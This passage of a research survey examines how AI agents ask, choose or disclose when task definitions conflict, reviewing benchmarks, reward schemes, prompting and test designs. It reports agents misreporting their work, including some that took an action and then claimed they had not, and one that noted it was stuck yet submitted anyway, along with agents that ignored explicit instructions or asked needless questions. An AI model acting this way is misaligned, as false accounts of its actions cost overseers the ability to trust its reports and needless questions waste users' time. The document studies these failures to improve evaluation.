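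| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The models could do most of the work but didn't get the information they needed. All of them had lower recall on software than Claude and Gemini had on SQL. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so many common programming patterns that they guess confidently, whereas a missing business rule is easier to notice.

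The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and mostly acted on false beliefs. In one SQL task, the business documents stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but GPT-5.4 used the column anyway to find places with "stable economic conditions". In another task, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Letting these models ask questions hardly changed their errors, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing.

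Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing blockers. It asked between four and five questions per task, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 8 of the 20 SQL failures where it could ask questions but still pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad. It found about as many blockers as Claude and passed nearly as many tasks, so most of its extra questions would only have taken up the colleague's time.

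Newer models do much better. In the paper's own results for both kinds of task together, GPT-5.5 passed 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. By 5 December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page included these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
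| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The scores appear to be pass rates, although Scale Labs doesn't label them. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking and 24% in the paper, so figures from the two sources aren't comparable. Within the ranking, the best Claude score has doubled, and the best GPT models have gone from failing almost everything to passing about two thirds. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks, because 200 of the 300 are public. The agents are also told about the colleague and instructed to ask about anything they can't resolve, so the scores don't show how often the models would ask without that reminder.

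### Why the benefit looks so large

HiL-Bench includes a task only if the reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking. This filter makes sense for a test of asking because it keeps lucky guesses from being counted as good judgement. But it also means that an agent that never asks scores close to zero by design, so the results greatly overstate how much asking would help on ordinary work.

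The number of blockers also keeps pass rates low, because each task has nearly four on average and an agent has to resolve all of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in only 41% of attempts. By contrast, a request for a count of inactive customers may contain just one conflict.

The April 2026 study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary work because they did not select tasks for being impossible without help. They started with 500 real bug reports and had GPT-5 rewrite each one, leaving out some of the information. In a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then let different models ask questions before the agent started work on 250 reports, and GPT-5 answered from the full version.

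| Who asked | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5's questions recovered about two thirds of the lost performance, a gain of 13 percentage points. GPT-5 asked about 39 questions for each additional task solved, compared with about 21 for CLARITI. Since each model asked all its questions at once, a user would be interrupted once per task, or seven to eight times for each additional task solved.

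The user probably also couldn't have answered many of the questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI were answerable, and these tended to be requests for something the user could copy or run, such as an error message, a version number or a ten-line example.

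Of the kinds of information that were missing, details of the error had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to make the fix and then software versions. This order is too statistically uncertain to rely on, but it differs from how often people leave out each kind. About 30% of GPT-5's questions were about how to reproduce the fault, and only 10% were about the error. The ranking probably doesn't apply to business terms, because a query that uses the wrong definition of "active customer" runs without an error message.

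### When an answer comes too late

In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They used 84 tasks with information removed and interrupted the agent at a set point to supply what was missing, with a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask for this information, so the results show the value of an answer at each stage, regardless of whether the agent would have known to ask.

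The table gives the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts. "Tool use" refers to short tasks of 6 to 20 actions.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
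| Goal, software | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, software | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Rule or threshold, software | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

The value of clarifying a goal fell steeply only in the tool-use tasks. In the software tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The office tasks were so hard that agents seldom succeeded even with complete instructions, and the timing of goal clarification had no clear effect on them. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer, but these results mostly don't support that. Each row covers only 18 to 31 model-task combinations, which is also why some late answers appear to beat full information.

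A definition of "active customer" is probably closest to the last row, because it is a rule for whom to include. An early answer is best. A late one still helps, but the agent wastes work before it arrives. In the software tasks, agents told at 10% had taken an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with 10.4 for agents told at 90%. Some of those actions may still have taught the agents something useful.

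An agent can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read their SQL task descriptions and ask questions, but not inspect the database or the business documents, its blocker recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements often appear in the task description. The agent at the invented firm wouldn't have that advantage, because two of the three definitions are outside its instructions.

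The two results are easier to reconcile if progress is measured by how far the agent has committed to a definition, rather than by how many steps it has taken. Reading the data dictionary doesn't commit the agent to a definition, but building a report on one does. In a ten-action task, an agent that reads first may already be past the first tenth when it asks, but little of its work depends on the answer yet.

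Models asked later than this when they chose the moment themselves. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of office tasks, using a prompt to warn the models that critical information might be missing and tell them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude, it completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11%.

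### How often agents ask in real use

Evidence from real users comes mostly from programming. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, dated up to September 2026, from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in roughly 4% to 5% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts, or about 15 objections for every question it asked.

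Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a different result. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The results may differ partly because the studies counted different things. Only 13% of the stops Anthropic classified were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% offered a choice between approaches and 12% requested missing passwords or access. The two groups of users also differ. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

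Asking a question first would not prevent most of developers' objections to coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find and sort 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent, across 20,574 sessions. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings followed from a gap in the request. For example, a developer asked for pagination (numbered pages), and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. Multiplying the two shares suggests that a question might have prevented about 12% of the episodes. This figure is rough because GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts on the cause only 72% of the time, and developers may never have noticed some wrong guesses.

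Another 38% of the episodes involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. Some of these agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, so the records include agents that asked too much as well as too little.

If 12% of the objections in Baumann and colleagues' data were also avoidable, those avoidable objections would make up between 5% and 6% of turns. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that Claude Code could usefully ask in more than 3% of turns, though asking in every other turn would be far too often. The mistakes are also usually repairable, since in about 90% of the episodes developers lost time or trust but their systems suffered no lasting damage. This favours disclosure for most of this work.

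### What a question costs the user

When an agent asks a question, the user has to recover from the interruption as well as type a reply. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites earlier findings that the effort of rebuilding context also leads to more errors and frustration.

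Recovery time can reverse the earlier decision about the sales manager's report, where asking took 5 minutes and choosing silently had an expected loss of 8 minutes. If she also needs 15 minutes to regain her concentration after the question, asking is clearly worse. For the mailing, the expected loss without asking was 160 minutes, so asking is still worthwhile even if she needs an hour to recover.

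These recovery times are for people deep in other work. A manager who has just sent a request is still thinking about it, so a question within the first minute probably disturbs her much less than the same question two hours later. She will also lose less time if the agent puts its questions in one message. HiL-Bench doesn't measure this, because Ask-F1 counts four questions the same whether they arrive together or interrupt someone four times in an afternoon.

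Some questions are avoidable. *CONTRA* (2026) gives the example of agents that ask about things already in the requirements. Its method for choosing what a coding agent should ask allows at most five questions and aims to include only those whose answers would change the program's behaviour.

People don't necessarily resent a question, though. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied than those who got a response straight away. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they rated the responses (5.6 out of 7 with questions, 5.4 without) or how demanding they found them to evaluate. Those who answered questions also reported less need to double-check the response, which is a benefit only if the response is right.

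### When the user's answer is wrong

Most of the gains were measured on the assumption that the person answering is right. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench returns the exact answer, Gulati and colleagues supplied the true missing fact, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user had the full report. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents question a simulated client, a second program checks each reply for accuracy and has it rewritten if necessary before the agent sees it.

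Real people are less reliable. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants said they knew what they wanted from a chatbot but couldn't put it into words. One said they stopped giving feedback after more than two basic mistakes, and another gave up on a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. If an agent asks poor questions early, users may therefore stop answering before it asks a good one.

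Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a simulated user answer one question in five with an unhelpful remark such as "Just go with your best guess." Their method still gave more correct answers than the alternatives when the agent decided for itself when to stop asking. An agent can recognise such a remark as unhelpful, but a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one. Evidence on how often users give confident wrong answers is hard to find.

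Wrong answers matter most where asking was only slightly better than choosing silently. Suppose the sales manager picks the wrong definition one time in five, perhaps because she misremembers what the status flag records. Asking then loses as much as it did when only half of the agent's questions got a useful reply, so it is slightly worse for the report than choosing silently but still much better for the mailing. The agent can reduce the risk by showing her the number of recipients and a few of their names before sending anything, since she may recognise a regular buyer who shouldn't be on the list.

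## How to train an agent to handle conflicting definitions

Most of the models tested so far rarely asked about a conflict or disclosed it unless told to, probably in part because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Three methods from 2026 change the scoring to reward useful questions. None of them directly rewards an agent for disclosing a conflict or following a rule about which definition takes precedence.

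### Why ordinary training favours silent choice

Suppose a training task asks for the number of inactive customers, and the marking program accepts only 3,800, the count based on purchases. An agent that assumes the user means purchases gets full marks, and so does one that checks first. Trinh and colleagues argue that neither rewarding finished tasks nor training on people's preferences penalises a model for confidently solving the wrong problem.

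In many training tasks, nobody is there to reply, so an agent gets no marks for asking which definition is meant, while an agent that guesses correctly 60% of the time gets 60% of the marks. If the marking program always uses the same definition, the agent can learn to guess that one every time.

Human ratings can have the same effect. A rater who sees a single reply may prefer one that gives a figure to one that asks a question, because the benefit of the question comes only in the next turn. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, mention an earlier remedy of simulating the following turns and labeling the replies by how the conversation turns out. Deng and colleagues add that the usual ratings reward fluent wording more than useful information, so models fall back on safe, generic questions.

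### Rewarding questions that find a real gap

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on HiL-Bench tasks, each with several blockers (gaps or conflicts). The reward had two parts:

- During the task, the model earned 0.3 for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one.
- At the end, it earned the share of the blockers that it had asked about.

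A model that asked about three of four blockers and wasted two questions would therefore score 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. The mailing has one conflict, so a model that asked a good question about it would score 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A model that picked a definition without asking would score 0, even if it picked the right one.

The team ran separate experiments for SQL and software, each with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out ones. Scale AI's own edition of the paper, *HiL Bench*, gives these results:

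| Held-out tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| SQL | Tasks passed | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software | Tasks passed | 1% | – | 7% |

The middle column is less certain because its source chart labels those numbers poorly. Each test had 30 tasks, so the gains amount to about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks passed. These gains are still encouraging because the reward didn't include passing the task.

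Trinh and colleagues see the transfer between domains as the strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. But some of the transfer may have occurred simply because the model became more willing to ask. Every task had blockers, so the model never practised on one where it should ask nothing, and asking more would have improved its results on both kinds of task. In a task with four blockers, a successful question adds 0.55 to the score and a wasted one subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of success.

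A rule of precedence could not have settled any of the blockers, so an agent trained only on these tasks might learn to ask about every conflict, including those its instructions already resolve.

### Rewarding replies that help

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, includes questions that need no clarification. One of the three parts of its reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

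The second is credit for what the user's reply contributes. A separate, unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

credit = 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

The method keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 2 so that one reply cannot dominate the score. The copy has to stay fixed because a model that scored its own questions would change the scoring as it learned. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

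The third part depends on whether the model asked at the right time, using labels that say which questions are ambiguous:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the sales manager means purchases, and the fixed copy gives the right mailing list a probability of 60% before she replies and nearly 100% afterwards. An agent that asks and then uses the right list earns about 1.45, made up of 1 for the answer, 0.3 for asking and about 0.15 for the reply. An agent that guesses purchases without asking is right by luck and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, less than half as much. If she had meant logins, the same guess would have earned −0.3.

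The main training data came from PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts, of which 16% are ambiguous. One question asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table covers two years. GPT-4o played the user and knew which year was meant. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations and then applied different parts of the reward, with these results on 1,952 test questions:

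| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: ask or answer | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Reward for the answer and the reply | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Reward for the answer and the timing | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

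The fourth row shows that adding a user to the training environment isn't enough. The model started out never asking, so training had few questions to reward. The reward for timing got it to ask, while the credit for replies mostly made its questions more useful. The prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?" about the operating loss and then gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

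The last column matters more than it seems because most of the questions are clear. If the test questions have the same mix, 1,000 of them would include 160 ambiguous ones. The model would ask for clarification on 140 of those and on 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its requests would be needless. The same method worked better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

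CIGAsk needs someone to label each training question as clear or ambiguous. This is easy if the developer writes the conflicting definitions, but much harder with a company's real requests.

### Comparing asking with going ahead

An informative question can still be useless. If two flights have the same airline but different arrival times, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user without helping to choose a flight. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give this example and measure a question by what it adds to the finished task. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

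1. A fixed model lists up to six things the agent could ask about, such as a date or a budget.
2. The agent continues five times from the same point, for a user with the same goal. It goes ahead normally in two runs and first asks about something on the list in the other three.
3. The benchmark scores each finished run. The value of a question is the average score of the runs that began with it, minus the average score of the runs without it.
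4. These values train a small additional model, the controller, to predict which questions will help. The same scores train the agent to choose questions and use the replies.
5. The process repeats with the improved agent, because a question loses value if the agent learns to manage without it and gains value if the agent learns to use the answer.

After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues and may still ask a question of its own.

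Suppose an agent always assumes that a simulated manager means purchases unless she corrects it, and asking her always leads to the right list. Asking is worth 1 when she means something else, because the agent would otherwise fail, and 0 when she means purchases, because it would succeed anyway. If 40% of the simulated managers mean something else, the average value of asking is 0.4. If all of them mean purchases, the value is 0 and the agent learns to choose silently. The simulated users in training therefore need to differ in what they mean, especially since models tend to share a default reading.

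Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on several benchmarks. The most relevant, IN3, mixes underspecified instructions with complete ones. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions. Across both kinds, it chose correctly between asking and going ahead 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model, 66.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 77.5% after training on examples.

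The 83.95% figure is an average over both kinds of instruction. The agent was right about 85.6% of the underspecified ones, so it must have been right about fewer than 84% of the complete ones, which means it asked a needless question about at least 16% of them. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues do not penalize a question unless the benchmark sets a penalty.

The controller phrases every question as "Could you tell me" followed by the missing item. This template would be a poor way to present three definitions with their counts. The method also has to replay the same moment several times for the same user, which is practical in a simulation but not with a real sales manager.

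### Setting the penalty for a question

An agent rarely knows for certain whether a conflict exists, so the penalty for asking decides how much suspicion justifies a question. Take a simple reward for the mailing, with 1 for the right recipients, 0 for the wrong ones and a deduction k for asking. Let q be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the definitions conflict. If they do, its best guess is right 60% of the time. The expected rewards are

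asking: 1 − k

going ahead: 1 − 0.4q

so asking pays if k < 0.4q.

| Penalty k | Reward for asking | The agent asks if the chance of a conflict is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.0125 | 0.9875 | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It never asks |

An agent that isn't penalized for asking questions asks about nearly everything, because the slightest doubt justifies a question. If the penalty for asking is above 0.4, the agent never asks, because the average loss from not asking is only 0.4 even when the definitions are certain to conflict.

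Developers should set the penalty for asking a question, k, separately for each task, by dividing the time a question takes by the time a mistake would take to repair. In the earlier example, a question took the manager 5 minutes and a wrong mailing took 400 minutes to repair, so k should be 5/400 = 0.0125. A wrong report took 20 minutes to redo, so k should be 5/20 = 0.25, and the agent should ask about a report only if the chance of a conflict is above 62.5%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would produce too few questions about mailings and too many about reports.

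The simulated user matters as much as the penalty. Deng and colleagues found that if the user reveals the goal in reply to a vague question, the agent can earn the reward without learning to ask good ones. They therefore used a simulated user that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. An unreliable user causes the opposite problem. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a three-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the smaller model's reply matched the user's real intention in only one of the eight cases they checked, and the trained agent asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions.

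Rewarding a model for asking questions that look good doesn't work well either. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The agent completed 15.4% of its tasks without this help. Completion fell to 13.2% when the reward was another model's rating of the questions, and rose to 17.8% when the reward measured how much the replies revealed about the user's goal.

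### Rewarding choices and disclosure

An agent trained by these methods may still ignore a stated order of precedence, or give a figure without mentioning the definition it rejected. Rewarding it for following the order won't necessarily teach it to disclose the conflict, or vice versa. For example, Pandey added a rule giving skill files precedence, which also led models to disclose conflicts less often. Training that rewards an agent only for following the order could have the same effect.

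Some existing scoring schemes could help train an agent to disclose conflicting definitions. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model read a search agent's answer and sources, then return one of three verdicts: the sources are consistent, the agent identified a conflict, or the agent missed one. Disagreements over definitions count as conflicts. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) scores several qualities from 0 to 4 each, including whether the agent describes the conflict, whether its confidence fits the evidence, and whether it seeks the missing information.

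A reward for only mentioning a conflict would be too easy to earn. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) found that agents tended to mention the conflicting information within the first tenth of their work and then often did nothing about it. A developer should therefore score the final output the user receives, not the agent's working notes.

Training should also penalize needless notes about assumptions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turned engineers' written briefs into technical specifications. The agent's notes mentioned an assumption in five of its six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones, so an engineer could not have used the notes to tell which specifications to check.

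### A proposal for training data

The following design would cover asking, choosing and disclosing together. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

A developer would start with a few hundred business tasks on realistic databases. For each key term, they would write two or three definitions and place them where an agent might find them, such as in its instructions, a data dictionary or a column description. They would then create four versions of every task, changing as little as possible between them:

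| Version | Acts silently | Asks, then acts | Acts and discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definitions give the same result | **1** | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| They conflict, and a stated rule settles it | 0.8 | 0.7 | **1** |
| They conflict, no rule applies, and the task is a report | 0 | 0.7 | **1** |
| They conflict, no rule applies, and the task is a mailing | 0 | **1** | 0 |

The numbers are rewards, and the best behaviour for each version is in bold. In the second row, the agent earns the rewards shown only if it uses the definition that the rule selects. It scores 0 if it uses any other definition. In the last two rows, a silent choice earns nothing even if the user meant that definition, so the agent isn't rewarded for a lucky guess.

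Half the tasks should have no conflict, with the rest split evenly among the other three versions. An agent would then have to tell the versions apart to average 1, since always acting silently would average 0.63, always asking 0.75 and always disclosing 0.78.

The simulated users should have different definitions in mind. The developer should also vary the order of the sources and which one the rule ranks highest. Otherwise the agent could learn to follow whichever source comes last, or to always count purchases. In a fifth version, the highest-ranking source could contain a definition that the firm has withdrawn, so that the agent learns when not to apply the rule.

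A program could do much of the scoring. It can use the list of recipients to identify which definition the agent used, and it can check the figures in the agent's disclosure against the true counts. It would score a disclosure that left out the rival definition, or gave a wrong count for it, as a silent choice. A person or another model would still have to judge whether a question from the agent presents the definitions clearly.

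The exact rewards are debatable. A firm whose staff dislike interruptions might lower the 0.7, and one that sends legally binding notices might score a wrong mailing at −5. The bigger risk is that invented conflicts are easier to spot than real ones, which build up over years and may use different words for the same idea. The developer should include conflicts from real company documents where possible, and keep some terms out of training to use in later tests.

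### Prompting alone

Changing a prompt is quicker than changing a model, and it can have a large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested different instructions with several commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. When told that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The team had also added a new tool for asking questions, which may explain some of the improvement.

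With the same wording, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 12%. It did better when the team removed its permission to infer answers from existing code when in doubt, and its best result was 15%, up from 3%. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse, so a firm that changes its agent may have to rewrite and retest its prompt.

These gains are larger than those from training Qwen3 32B, but GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model. The tasks also favour insistent prompts, because every task contains something to ask about. On a more ordinary mix of tasks, the same instruction could easily make an agent ask constantly. When the engineering agent in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* was merely allowed to ask, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings but also asked 45 questions about tasks that were already complete. In Li and colleagues'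 tests, the model that could choose between asking and answering asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

Prompting looks more promising for disclosure. As described earlier, adding one sentence was enough to make two coding agents report the inconsistencies they found. A firm that can't train its own model could start by adding a similar sentence to its prompt, along with its rule for which definition takes precedence, and require the agent to ask a question only before actions that nobody can undo.

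## How to test an agent on conflicting definitions

A firm that has given its agent a rule of precedence, or trained it to ask, still has to find out whether the agent behaves as intended. The simplest test compares the agent's final answer with a correct one and counts the matches. When definitions conflict, that test rewards luck. Suppose half of the managers who want a list of inactive customers mean purchases and half mean logins. An agent that never asks will be right about half the time. If it asks in a share n of the tasks, always gets a useful reply and guesses in the rest, its expected score is

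n + (1 − n)/2 = (1 + n)/2

An agent that asks about half the conflicts therefore scores 75%, only 25 points more than one that never asks. As in training, a fixed answer key can reward an agent that always guesses the same definition, and an agent that asks gets no credit if nobody is there to reply.

A developer can remove most of the luck from the score by using Sullutrone and colleagues' measure, which gives credit only if the agent gets the task right for two users who mean different things by the same term. An agent that always picks purchases scores 0, and one that picks at random scores 25%. But a low score still doesn't show whether the agent missed the conflict, ignored a rule, or noticed the problem and didn't mention it.

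### Matched versions of one task

The test below adapts the training tasks proposed earlier and adds methods from several benchmarks published in 2026. Nobody has run it in this form. It uses two of the invented firm's definitions, the purchase rule in the agent's instructions and the login rule in the data dictionary, and changes as little as possible from one version to the next.

| Version | What the agent has | Right behaviour |
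|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Both sources contain the purchase rule | Report 3,800, with no question or warning |
| No effect | The dictionary allows 91 days instead of 90, but no customer's last purchase falls on the extra day | Report 3,800 without asking; a brief note is harmless |
| Settled | The dictionary contains the login rule, and the instructions say that the dictionary prevails | Report 5,200 and name the rule used |
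| Open report | The same two definitions, with nothing to rank them | Report one figure and disclose the other definition and its count |
| Open mailing | The same sources, but the task is to email the offer | Ask which customers the user means, and send nothing before the reply |

Neighbouring versions differ in one respect, so a change in the agent's behaviour has one likely cause. If it reports 3,800 in the settled version, it has ignored the rule. If it treats the open report and the open mailing alike, it isn't considering whether anyone can undo the work.

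The test also needs a version of the mailing in which the definitions don't conflict, because otherwise an agent that asks before every mailing would pass. Both requests should explicitly authorise the agent to send the emails, so that any question it asks is about the definition and not permission.

An agent that always acts silently fails both open versions. One that asks whenever two sources differ fails the no-effect and settled versions. One that always goes ahead and discloses fails only the open mailing. The developer should therefore report the result for each version as well as the share of terms for which the agent got every version right. That share is a strict measure because one mistake fails the whole term.

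The strongest support for matched tasks comes from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other has a single change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy policy. In the altered version, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

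An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first task and refuses or asks in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task passes with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28% of pairs passed and a high of 40%, by Claude Opus 4.7. For conflicting requirements, the average was 33%. When the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had already appeared in a tool's output to the agent.

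The models also refused or asked about as often when an altered task involved an action that would change something (63%) as when it only called for information (62%). These were different tasks, so some of the similarity may be accidental. Comparing the open report with the open mailing would be a cleaner test because both use the same customers and definitions.

The scoring in *AGENTABSTAIN* would need changes for this test. It treats a refusal and a question as equally good, but an agent that flatly refuses to send the mailing should fail, since the manager could resolve the conflict in a sentence. It would also probably fail an agent that wrote the open report and disclosed the conflict, even though that is the right behaviour for that task.

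### Definitions together and apart

Each version should run in two arrangements. In one, the agent's instructions quote the dictionary entry beside the purchase rule. In the other, the entry is in its own file among files unrelated to the task. With two users for each open version, one term takes 16 runs, and 50 terms take 800.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* introduced a benchmark in August 2026 with 541 conflicts in what an assistant remembers about 40 invented people. None of the conflicts has a single right answer. In some, a person's preference depends on a context that the request leaves out. In others, the person keeps changing a habit, or two sources conflict, such as a written policy on insurance claims and a verbal exception.

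Five models received the complete set of memories, and two other models scored their responses on five qualities, using the same 0-to-4 scale. Even the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20, and every model got its lowest marks for asking. Conflicts that depended on context were the easiest, averaging 14.8 points from one judge, compared with 11.9 for disagreements between sources.

In a second arrangement, a separate memory system first extracted the memories from long conversations. The four systems tested preserved the whole conflict in 46% to 92% of cases. When they did, the models recognised and explained it about equally well whichever system had supplied it, so much of the difference between systems came from evidence that never reached the model. In a subset of 60 cases, adding six memories on related topics but irrelevant to the conflict lowered the average total score from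 13.3 to 12.6.

If an agent handles the invented firm's definitions well when they are together but badly when they are apart, it needs better instructions for searching the files. If it does badly both ways, better searching won't help, because it mishandles the definitions even when it has them.

### Four separate scores

A single mark for each run would hide most of what the matched versions reveal. Four scores would keep the possible failures apart:

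| Score | What to check | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the agent mentions both definitions, or runs a query for each | A person or a model reading the log |
| Definition used | Which definition the figure or mailing list matches | A program with the correct results for each definition |
| Asking or proceeding | Whether the agent asked, and whether any email went out first | A program reading the log of actions |
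| Disclosure | Whether the final message gives both definitions, their sources and the right counts | A program for the counts, a person or a model for the wording |

Suppose the agent emails the 3,800 customers who have stopped buying and then tells the manager, accurately, that the data dictionary would have selected 5,200. The agent should have told the manager about the conflict before sending the emails. If the manager happened to mean purchases, the agent would still pass a test that checks only the final result. Liu and colleagues found a more serious form of this mistake in 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should not have acted. The agent took the action and then claimed that it had not. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 10% on tasks that involved changing the system. A tester can catch this only by comparing the action log with the final message.

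Separate scores of this kind appear in *Accurate but Not Humble*, the October 2026 study of how agents handle evidence that contradicts what they believe or what another source says. It measures three behaviours:

- Identify is an F1 score for recognising conflicts before the final message. It falls if the agent misses conflicts or reports them in tasks that have none.
- Solve is the share of recognised conflicts after which the agent made a new tool call, repeated no earlier call and finished normally.
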